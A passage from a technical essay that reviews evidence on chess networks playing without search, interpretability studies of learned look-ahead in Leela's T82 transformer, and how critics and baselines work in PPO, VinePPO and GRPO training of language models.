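Value play is again stronger, by 92 points for Chessformer and 72 for the convolutional network. Each rating is uncertain by 36 to 40 points, so these two gaps may not differ. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes an earlier version of the design, for which the gap was only 38 points (2347 and 2385). Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual advantage on puzzles at about 150 points. The advantage varies a lot, but value play was stronger in all five networks rated both ways in these tournaments.

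Monroe and colleagues assume that choosing a move by value takes 20 network evaluations, which they call a conservative estimate. The real number is probably higher, since positions in the training data of Ruoss and colleagues have about 29 legal moves on average. Even with 20 evaluations, Chessformer needs 152 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move by value, compared with 7.6 billion by policy. Its policy head alone outplays the 270M transformer with less than a fiftieth of the computation.

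The convolutional Leela, which has 512 filters and a depth of 40, scores 2168 by value, whereas the Leela that Ruoss and colleagues tested scores 2418. The results come from different networks in different tournaments, so they don't contradict each other. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven layers to reach the opposite corner. This is a handicap in chess, where a bishop or queen can cross the whole board in one move.

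The stronger network, T82, is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues call it convolutional. Its full file name, T82-768x15x24h, includes the number of attention heads, which convolutional networks of this kind don't have. Sandmann and colleagues, who studied the network's internals, describe it as a transformer with 15 layers and 24 attention heads. Ruoss and colleagues themselves refer to Chessformer as "another transformer-based" Leela design. The confusion may come from Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks*, the page they downloaded T82 from, which lists its dimensions under "Filters" and "Blocks". These are terms for convolutional networks, but the page also uses them for networks that are certainly transformers.

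Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* compares the project's networks by policy alone, and places a transformer with T82's dimensions 179 points above the project's strongest convolutional network. Across the two tournaments, T82's policy head is rated 196 points above the convolutional Leela's. These gaps are similar, so most of the difference between the two Leelas seems to come from the networks rather than the choice of opponents.

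### ChessBench: learning to predict Stockfish

AlphaZero and Leela learned their values from the results of games. The 270M transformer learned from ChessBench, a dataset Ruoss and colleagues built from 10 million Lichess games, played mostly by humans of widely varying skill. They extracted every distinct position and had Stockfish score it and each legal move. At 50 milliseconds per score, the scoring would have taken a single machine about 24 years.

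Stockfish gives its scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted each score c to a win percentage with the formula

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·c)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes a win probability of 59%, three pawns 75% and ten pawns 97.5%. Any forced checkmate becomes 100%, however many moves it takes. The network sorts these percentages into 128 bins, but the number of bins matters little. A smaller network solved 83.0% of puzzles with 16 bins and 83.8% with 128. With 16 bins, each bin is more than six percentage points wide, but the player compares the averages of the predicted distributions, and these can differ between two moves that fall into the same bin.

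The variety of training positions matters much more. With duplicates removed, the starting position and popular openings appeared no more often in training than any other position. When the researchers restored the natural frequencies, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. TD-Gammon saw a wide range of positions because backgammon uses dice, but in chess the variety has to be arranged deliberately.

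Good play also takes a large network. In the Chessformer tournament, Ruoss and colleagues' three transformers scored 2044 with 9 million parameters, 2257 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. Even the smallest has about a thousand times as many parameters as Tesauro's 1992 backgammon network. This fits Baxter and colleagues' view that *small* networks can't handle chess tactics at one ply. Memorised answers can't plausibly explain the larger networks' success, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appear in the training data.

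### Learning values or learning moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets, using 9-million-parameter networks trained on a million games. The network that learned action values solved 83.3% of puzzles, the one that learned state values solved 77.5%, and the one that imitated Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. But each position provides about 29 action values and only one state value and one best move, so the action-value network had 1.6 billion labels and the other two had about 55 million each. They therefore repeated the comparison with 40 million labels for each network. The table gives ratings relative to the imitating network in each tournament.

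| Training target | Puzzles, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network leads the state-value network by 235 points, but with equal data it trails by 12, which is within the margin of error. Unequal data therefore explains essentially all of the difference. The imitator is still about 250 points behind with the same number of labels, so its weakness must have another cause. Ruoss and colleagues think a best-move label carries less information, because it doesn't indicate how good the move is, or whether the second-best move is almost as good or loses the game. They expect that training on the full distribution of Stockfish's preferences would close most of the gap.

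The tie between the two value networks bears on the assembly argument because only the state-value player has the rules of chess as a world model. If that model accounted for much of the playing strength, the state-value player would clearly win when both have the same amount of data, but it doesn't. At least in this small network, training can build the immediate consequences of a move into the evaluator.

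These tests also show that an evaluator can play well while ranking most moves poorly. The action-value network chose Stockfish's best move in 63.0% of test positions, but its rank correlation with Stockfish over all legal moves was only 0.259, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. This means it put roughly 63% of pairs of moves in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Most legal moves in a chess position are bad, so rank correlation counts many mistakes that don't affect play, such as confusing the twentieth-best move with the twenty-fifth.

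### The effect of network depth

A network could in principle carry out one step of a search in each layer, so Ruoss and colleagues tested whether more layers help. They kept the number of parameters constant by making the layers narrower as they added more.

| Layers | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 54.7% | 40.5% | 79.5% | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Networks with eight layers do much better than those with two or four, but adding more layers brings only tiny gains. The tests used 1,000 puzzles, so the differences among the three deepest networks could easily be due to chance. The four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, probably because its training run went badly and not because of its depth.

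Ruoss and colleagues conclude that depth is important up to about 16 layers. If the networks played by searching one step further with each layer, one might expect 32 layers to do better than 16. The plateau counts slightly against that idea, though the deeper network's narrower layers may have cancelled a benefit from the extra depth. Search isn't needed to explain the improvement up to eight layers, because other computations, such as judging an exchange of pieces, also take several steps that each depend on the one before.

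### How play without search goes wrong

The oddest failure occurs in positions that are already won. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which their 9M transformer could force checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to checkmate in five. Both moves had a training target of 100%, so training did not favour the faster win. The network stores no plan between turns, so on the next turn it may start on a different route to checkmate. Each move keeps the win, but the game may make no progress, and a longer game leaves more chances for a real mistake. As a result, the network sometimes draws or even loses from an overwhelmingly winning position.

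The choice of target causes much of this trouble, and a discount would help. If each move of delay reduced the value of a win by 1%, checkmate in three would be worth 97.0% and checkmate in five 95.1%, a difference of more than two bins. Ruoss and colleagues instead added a rule that gives their player a little help from search, but only in positions it is already winning. When its top five moves all score above 99%, the player checks the position with Stockfish and, if Stockfish confirms the scores, plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest.

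A second failure occurs because the transformers receive only the current board. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, but the networks can't detect whether a position has occurred before. The researchers added a check that sets a move's score to 50% if it would immediately produce the third occurrence, but an opponent can still steer the game towards a forced repetition several moves ahead. AlphaZero and Leela receive earlier positions as part of their input, so not all evaluators have this weakness.

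Tactical mistakes are a more fundamental weakness of playing without search. Strong human players reviewed the 270M transformer's games for Ruoss and colleagues and found that, in most of its losses to other bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop, the opponent replied by advancing a pawn, and the bishop was lost. A four-ply search would have reached the position where the opponent takes the bishop. In another game, the network gave its highest rating to a move that Stockfish rated as bad, but one move later its evaluation matched Stockfish's. Searching one move deeper would probably have corrected the error in time.

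Miłosz and colleagues measured how such mistakes increase with the length of a tactic. They tested the policy head of a released Chessformer network on puzzles with a forced checkmate, and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move preserved the forced checkmate.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles are harder partly because they require more correct moves, and partly because the first move is harder to find when mate is further away. After the correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If these positions are as hard as the other mates in four, the network must find the first move about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for a mate in four and 94% for a mate in three. Still, a mate in five takes nine plies, so a network that solves more than half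 of them in a single pass may be doing some lookahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) investigates this possibility in an earlier Leela network.

Evaluators also perform worse on unfamiliar positions. Fischer random chess shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces but leaves the rules almost unchanged. The 9M transformer's rating against bots was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this variant. The two ratings come from different pools, but Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the shift in positions is too large for their networks to handle. A search could offset some of these errors by checking the consequences of each move, but the positions it scored at the end would still be unfamiliar.

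### Is one-ply play already a search?

Monroe and Chalmers describe value play as emulating "a search of depth 1", so the value-only results for AlphaZero and Leela may not count as play without search. Two other results show strong play without search however value play is classified. The 270M transformer reaches 2299 without receiving any future board, and Leela's policy head reaches 2292 without comparing any scores.

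### How far the ratings can be trusted

On Lichess, the 270M transformer has a rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans, a difference of almost 600 points. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Humans often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two groups' ratings may not be on the same scale. Bots are also better at punishing tactical mistakes. The ratings come from 228 games against bots and 174 against humans, so neither is extremely precise, but chance can't explain a gap this large.

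A network's rating also depends on the speed of the games. Sandmann and colleagues entered Leela's T82 policy network on Lichess at three speeds, and its ratings were 2306 in bullet (the fastest games), 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. The network computes its moves the same way at every speed, so the differences must come mainly from its opponents and how much time they had.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid using the term "grandmaster" for networks that play without search, because the evidence from games against humans consists of online blitz and one short exhibition, and nobody has tested these networks in long games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the exhibition, in which a Leela policy network won all five games against a player rated above 2100. That is a good result, but grandmasters are usually rated at least 2500, so it is weak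 evidence that the network could beat one.

Comparisons within a single tournament are more reliable, though they also depend on who takes part. In the first version of their study, Ruoss and colleagues had only seven players, and AlphaZero scored 1620 by policy, 1853 by value and 2502 with search. Value play beat policy play by 233 points, close to the 215 in the later version, but search added another 649 points, compared with 478 later. The ranking of the three ways of playing is well supported, but the exact gain from search is uncertain.

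Puzzle accuracy doesn't depend on opponents, but it measures a narrower skill than playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of their Chessformer network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, while its playing strength fell by 258 points. Most positions in a game have no winning tactic, and a network that gets better at finding tactics can get worse at playing those positions. The original Chessformer's lead on puzzles is therefore more meaningful because its rating improved as well.

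### Evaluators that learned from search

Every strong chess network in these comparisons learned either from games played with search or from Stockfish's searches, which is the most serious objection to using these networks against the assembly argument. The chess results show that a trained evaluator can be very useful without search, but training one without access to search would require another source of training signal.

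The amount of search behind the labels may matter less than expected. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to score each move, the puzzle accuracy of a 9M-parameter network barely changed, going from 84.0% to 83.3%. A small network evidently can't use the extra precision. This doesn't show that labels made without search would work, since Stockfish can examine many positions even in 50 milliseconds.

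Miłosz and colleagues removed search from part of the training. They had the Chessformer network play against itself without search and used its value head to estimate whether each move had improved the position. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, but they warn that picking the best of many versions probably exaggerates the gain. The value head could therefore help the policy improve slightly without search, but the network had already learned from searched games. The extra training covered only about two million positions, too few to show how strong a chess evaluator could become if it never learned from search.

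## Whether chess networks look ahead internally

Leela's value head earned a rating of 2418 without a search program, but the network passes each position through 15 layers before it produces a score. The earlier layers could work out likely future moves for the later ones to use. If so, part of the value head's strength comes from a small look-ahead inside the network, and its rating overstates what an evaluator can do without look-ahead. AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a podcast interview with a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, raises the question of whether networks look ahead internally when they play good chess with one *forward pass*, a single run through the layers, per move.

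The 2048 players described earlier add up numbers from lookup tables, and TD-Gammon's network has a single hidden layer, so neither has enough steps of computation to work out a move, then the reply, then the next move. The case that an evaluator can be useful without search therefore doesn't depend on chess. But the chess networks are much deeper, and their strength could come from recognising patterns, looking ahead, or both.

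A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. To search, it would also have to compare several lines of play.

### Three kinds of evidence from Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues studied T82, the Leela transformer that Ruoss and colleagues entered in their tournament. They needed positions that simple rules of thumb can't solve, so they started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each at least three plies long, and applied three filters:

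- A tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%.
- T82 had to give each of those moves at least 50%.
- The tiny network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. T82 keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about the rook move, the third ply, in the activations for h4.

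Their first method was *activation patching*. They made a copy of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn, that made the correct move bad but barely affected the tiny network's output. They then ran T82 on the original puzzle, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the correct move's probability fell, the replaced activations had held information T82 needed.

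In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third ply lowered the *log odds* of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

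The second kind of evidence comes from T82's *attention heads*, which carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. In a head called L12H12, one weight controls how much information passes from the third ply's destination square to the first ply's. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 to zero together.

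Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles longer than three plies, Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the type of piece that moves on the third ply and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where that piece lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect, which suggests that T82 uses the matching heads to compute what the piece could do from its new square.

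A probe trained to predict where the third ply would land, given the first ply's destination, was right 92% of the time on T82's activations and 15% of the time on those of a network with random weights.

These results are good evidence that T82 uses information about a future move to choose the current one. Patching and cutting weights are especially convincing because they change the network's choice, whereas a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. It is much less clear how often this happens in ordinary games. The filters selected difficult puzzles that T82 solves. In 83% of these, compared with only 47% of the unfiltered puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, where L12H12's single weight mattered less than its other weights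 combined.

The destination of the opponent's reply also had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's first move look worse.

These experiments measure the policy head's output, but the layers they examine also feed the value head. The value head only compresses each square's 768 activations to 32 numbers and passes them through a few more layers, so most of the computation behind its score must happen in the shared body. Jenner and colleagues repeated the patching and the cuts, this time measuring the value head's win probability, and got similar results. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49, about as much as it lowered the log odds of the correct move. At least in these puzzles, then, the value head's score depends on more than matching patterns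 in the current board.

If training produced this mechanism, the network learned a form of look-ahead that no programmer designed. But T82, like the other strong chess networks, learned from search, so its look-ahead isn't evidence that training without search would produce the same mechanism.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

The rook move in the example is only two plies beyond the current move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of later moves in the same network, up to the seventh ply. The count starts with the move the network is about to play, so a seven-ply line contains four moves by the player and three by the opponent. The evidence for the seventh ply is weak, because a probe for its destination square was only slightly more accurate on T82 than on a random network, and patching that square had a small effect.

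How much a future move matters depends on the pattern of captures. Patching the third ply's destination has the largest effect when the opponent has just captured the player's piece and the player then moves elsewhere, and the smallest when the player recaptures on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz found the same order for the fifth ply, and L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth and seventh plies in some puzzles. There would be no obvious reason for this reuse if the network had memorised separate tricks for each distance. But L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head matters more in other lines, so the machinery is far from fully general.

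Cruz also tested whether T82 considers more than one line. The test used puzzles in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about what followed each one. Of about four million puzzles, 609 met these and other conditions. Patching the third ply's destination square in one line often made T82 more likely to choose the first move of the other line.

This suggests that T82 represents the continuations of both moves, but not necessarily that it compares them internally. The policy head's probabilities must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the others'. The comparison may happen only in this final step, which the designers built in. Cruz examined only the policy head and concluded that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

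### The case for pattern recognition

A network could learn patterns that span several moves. For example, it might learn that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach an open file beside the king. To recognise this pattern, it would need information about the rook's future square, so patching that square would affect the network's choice even if it never worked through the moves in order.

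*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a LessWrong post, argues against learned search in Leela and tests the idea by comparing the network's policy head, which rates moves, with its value head, which estimates the game's outcome. If the network chooses the first move of a forced checkmate because it has calculated the mate, its value head should predict a win. If it only recognises the move as promising, the win estimate might stay low.

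The test used problems that people had composed, which are unlike the positions in Leela's training games. Of 54,424 valid problems, 1,895 had only one winning move, and 1,274 of these were checkmates in fewer than ten moves. In these mates, the value head's average estimate of the chance of winning was about 40% when the policy head chose the winning move and about 30% when the policy head missed it. The estimate did not fall as the mates got longer, and the policy head chose the right first move more often in long mates than in short ones, whereas a player who calculates would normally find longer mates harder.

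Jenner replied that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't see why it works. The earlier study removed such cases by discarding puzzles that the tiny network could solve. Jenner predicted that, on the composed problems, the tiny network would give the correct first move a substantial probability and Leela would often get later moves wrong. Neither tested these predictions during the exchange. They disagreed less than their titles suggest. p.b. accepted that the results could come from a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead, and Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

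Composed problems also differ from game positions in ways that affect the comparison by length. The composer of a short mate has only a few moves to surprise the solver, so its first move is often the strangest. In the Chessformer test by Miłosz and colleagues, which counted every move, not just the first, accuracy did fall as the mates got longer.

The 40% estimate is weaker evidence against look-ahead than it appears, because V(s) is an average over the moves the policy might play. Suppose the policy gives the only winning move a probability of 40% and splits the rest among moves that don't win. It chooses the right move, but a value head that matched this policy would estimate about a 40% chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues found that T82's value head behaves roughly like this. They compared its estimate for each puzzle position with the average of its estimates after every legal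 move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. On the puzzles T82 got wrong, the direct estimate of winning was 21.6% and the weighted average was 23.0%. On the puzzles it solved, the figures were 63.0% and 70.4%.

### When the final layer overrules the look-ahead

The puzzles T82 got wrong in that comparison are the 8,648 positions mentioned earlier, in which an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues found them by switching off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and reading the move from the policy head. They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and found the same mechanisms, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third ply's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the puzzles T82 solves.

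They also estimated how often the intermediate answer depends on look-ahead, using 2,068 of these puzzles in which patching had a clear effect and the second-to-last layer still favoured the correct move. Cutting L12H12's connection from the third ply's destination to the first ply's removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections instead. When they also cut the same connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, so T82 still ranked the correct move first in more than half of the puzzles. The 29.9% and 44.4% figures are minimum estimates, because the information may reach the first ply's destination by other routes.

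The last layers must then replace the correct move with another. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% of the puzzles T82 replaces the line's first move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a learned bias toward safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they shifted the activations in layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

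The shift is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but not that this preference suppresses a line the network had calculated. In a broader set of puzzles, the same change solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so making a network favor aggressive moves should help even if it hasn't calculated anything. The experiments with cut connections are better evidence that look-ahead had contributed to the rejected answers.

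When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average, so the errors don't come from the training target. T82's network can therefore contain a working look-ahead mechanism and still play worse than a short search would.

### Tests for the value head

The value-only ratings come from one-ply play, so the value head has to detect tactics the *opponent* could play next to avoid a blunder. T82 always encodes the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so any look-ahead it does in puzzles could help here too. The table shows how well its value head recognises a win in the two sets of puzzles, before and after the first correct move.

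| Puzzles | Number | Estimated chance of winning | After the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by T82 | 23,601 | 63.0% | 88.6% |
| Found by an earlier layer but rejected | 8,648 | 21.6% | 75.6% |

After one correct move, the value head's average estimate rises by 26 points in the solved puzzles and by 54 in the others. It would hardly change if the value head reliably looked several plies ahead. A one-ply player that allowed a tactic from the second group would put the opponent's chance of winning at only about 22%. An outside search can therefore add a good deal to whatever look-ahead the value head benefits from.

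The 41-point gap between the two sets is also much larger than the gap of about ten points in the composed problems. This supports Jenner's view that the choice of puzzles matters, but some of the larger gap results from how the sets were selected, which depended partly on how confident T82 was in the correct moves.

Shallow networks would provide a cleaner test, since a network with only a few layers has little room to work through a line move by move. If shallow and deep value networks predicted results equally well in quiet positions, but the shallow ones failed increasingly as tactics got longer, look-ahead would be a likely explanation. Ruoss and colleagues' comparison of network depths measured overall puzzle accuracy without separating these cases. The layer-by-layer readings of Sandmann and colleagues give a rough indication for the policy head:

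| Last layer used | Input only | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Most of the playing strength appears in the last three layers, starting with the one that contains L12H12. This is consistent with look-ahead but is weak evidence for it, because the earlier layers were trained to pass information to later ones rather than choose moves themselves. A shallow network trained from scratch would probably play much better than these truncated versions. No published study appears to have trained value networks of different depths and compared them on tactics of different lengths.

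The experiments by Jenner and colleagues described above measured value outputs before and after patching. They show that the value head uses information about future moves in selected puzzles, but not how many rating points it gains from this. Someone could measure the gain by disabling the look-ahead connections and having the value head play whole games at one ply, but nobody seems to have published such a test. It would be difficult because the relevant connection depends on the squares in each line of play, and disabling an entire attention head would also remove whatever else it does.

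A third approach uses positions where one side has fewer pieces but a forced win. An evaluator will score these positions as lost for that side if it relies on material instead of looking ahead. In a partial test using the composed problems, p.b. found that even when Leela chose the winning move, its average win estimate fell to almost zero if the winning side was far behind in material. Sandmann and colleagues describe a position in which Black can sacrifice the queen and force checkmate on the next move. The value head gives Black an 8.3% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 99.3% after it.

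These positions show that the value head can miss a short forced win, but they don't show whether it looks ahead when it gets a position right. A stricter test would use pairs of positions with the same material that differ in one detail, which decides whether the combination works. It would then check whether the win estimate changes with the true result. The altered puzzles in the patching experiments resemble such pairs, but the researchers chose them partly by how T82's own outputs changed, so using them would bias the test.

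## Critics in actor-critic training

In ordinary actor-critic training, the critic is used only to train the policy, whereas the value heads of chess and Go programs choose moves or guide a search that chooses them. Critics are therefore the clearest case of the "training-aid" sense of reward described earlier.

### One update of PPO

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is one of the best-known actor-critic methods. Each update has five steps:

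1. The current policy acts for a while, and the program records each situation s_t, action a_t and reward r_t. In a language model, an action is one token (a word or part of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Often the only reward comes at the end, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
2. The critic predicts V(s_t) for every recorded situation.
3. The program estimates the advantage of each action from the rewards and the critic's predictions.
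4. It adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.
5. It adjusts the critic to bring its predictions closer to the returns.

The third step usually relies on *generalised advantage estimation*. It starts from the critic's error over a single action,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

and adds up the errors that follow, with shrinking weights:

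Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ works as it did in TD-Gammon. At λ = 0, the estimate depends on one reward and the critic's prediction for the next situation. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus the critic's prediction for the current situation, G_t − V(s_t).

For the policy step, let ρ be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

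min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. This keeps the new policy close to the old one, which the advantages describe. The critic's own loss is the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target, Â_t plus the critic's previous prediction. At λ = 1, this target is just the return.

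### A two-step example

Suppose a robot grips a cup, pours from it, and receives a reward of 1 if it spills nothing. It is equally likely to grip carefully or hastily. Under its current policy, it pours without spilling 90% of the time after a careful grip and 70% of the time after a hasty one, so the value at the start is 0.8. One parameter controls the choice of grip. After each attempt, this parameter changes in proportion to a weight multiplied by +0.5 if the grip was careful or −0.5 if it was hasty.

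Without a critic, the weight is the final reward. Careful successes push the parameter up by 0.5, hasty successes push it down by 0.5, and failures leave it unchanged. The average push is 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.35) = 0.05, which is in the right direction, but the variance is 0.1975. The robot needs about 79 attempts before the noise in the average is as small as the signal. If the program subtracts the critic's estimate of 0.8 from the reward, successes have a weight of 0.2 and failures have a weight of −0.8. The average push is still 0.05, but the variance falls to 0.0375, and 15 attempts are enough.

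| Weight | Critic | Average push | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | None | 0.05 | 0.1975 |
| λ = 1 | Exact | 0.05 | 0.0375 |
| λ = 1 | Predicts 0.4 at the start | 0.05 | 0.0775 |
| λ = 0 | Exact | 0.05 | 0 |
| λ = 0 | Predicts 0.8 everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| λ = 0 | Swaps the values of the two grips | −0.05 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the critic's prediction serves as a *baseline*. The program subtracts the same number whichever grip the robot chose, so its effects on the two grips cancel on average. Even a very inaccurate critic therefore leaves the average update unchanged, and one that predicts half the true value still removes 61% of the variance. At λ = 0, an exact critic removes all the noise, but the robot learns to prefer whichever grip the critic scores higher, even if that is the hasty one.

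### How far critics are from the true values

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) made an early check of critics' accuracy by training PPO and a related algorithm on simulated walking robots. The critics matched their training targets closely, even in situations held out from training, but were about 50% off the true values. When λ is below 1, the targets include the critic's own earlier predictions, so a critic can match its targets even when both are wrong.

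Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a much more accurate value function to five million samples from the current policy. Using it as the baseline made updates far less noisy than using the critic. With the usual 2,000 samples per update, the critic looked only slightly better than no baseline. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward, so a small improvement in each update must add up. More accurate critics seem to help further. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, searched randomly altered copies of the critic for one that fitted better, and the resulting policies learned from fewer samples and earned more reward.

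Critics are easier to check in language models, because a researcher can have the model continue many times from any point in an answer. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model training on competition mathematics problems. They split each solution into steps and used the success rate of 256 continuations from each step as its true value. The share of the critic's predictions within 0.05 of this value rose slowly during training, to about 65%.

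The critic was much worse at comparing steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one the highest score. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, as expected by chance, and it improved only slightly later. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that early steps resemble ones the critic has memorised, while later steps are more varied.

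The critics had done well on a standard check, with an *explained variance* (the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for) between 0.7 and 0.9. But most of this variation can come from differences between problems. If the true values have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the critic explains 80% of their variance, its typical error is about 0.18. That is small compared with the gap between an easy problem and a hard one but large compared with the effect of a typical step, since Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success.

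Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, observed this split directly in a newer model. As training went on, the critic got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions within each answer became flatter. They hardly changed from one point to the next, even though the true values often changed sharply.

### How a weak critic can still help

The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues tested would have been almost useless for choosing the next step. But they trained with λ = 1, which worked best in their experiments. With this setting, the critic's score for the next step does not enter the advantage of the current one, so the critic only has to provide a reasonable baseline. It can do this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10%, a correct answer gets a weight of 0.1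 on the first and 0.9 on the second, so training concentrates on the less expected success.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with the average result of nine continuations from each step. It then weights each step by how much that step changed the estimated chance of success, as in the λ = 0 rows of the table. With the other settings unchanged, VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO with both models and on both problem sets tested. Each update took up to five times as long, but VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time PPO took with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and in two thirds of the time with the larger one. PPO's critic was therefore losing information that could have improved the policy.

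### Training without a critic

If a critic mainly supplies a baseline for each problem, there is a simpler way to get one. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward R_i with the group's average:

A_i = (R_i − mean) / standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, whether or not it contributed to the result. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

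The main reason to train without a critic is to save memory and computation. *Reinforced MLLM* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) explains that PPO has to train the policy and the critic at the same time. In language models, the critic is usually a second copy of the whole network. Kazemnejad and colleagues calculate that this takes another 112 gigabytes of memory for a model with 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model from 2025, was trained with GRPO, which has no critic, on problems whose answers a program could check. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that open-source developers then largely abandoned critics.

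GRPO doesn't train a critic. It estimates V for a prompt by averaging the rewards of a group of newly sampled responses. This requires many attempts from the same starting point, which is easy with a prompt but hard with a walking robot. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning. It also notes that REINFORCE, the most basic policy-gradient method, works unexpectedly well on language models, so the group average can't be the only reason GRPO succeeds.

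### Repairing the critic

Two methods from 2025, VC-PPO and VAPO, kept the critic and changed how training uses λ. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of 0.95^999 in the first token's advantage, which is less than 10⁻²². Early tokens therefore learn almost entirely from the critic's predictions. VC-PPO sets λ separately for the two networks, so the critic can learn from actual results (λ = 1) while the policy uses a lower value. VAPO also adapts the policy's λ to the length H of the answer:

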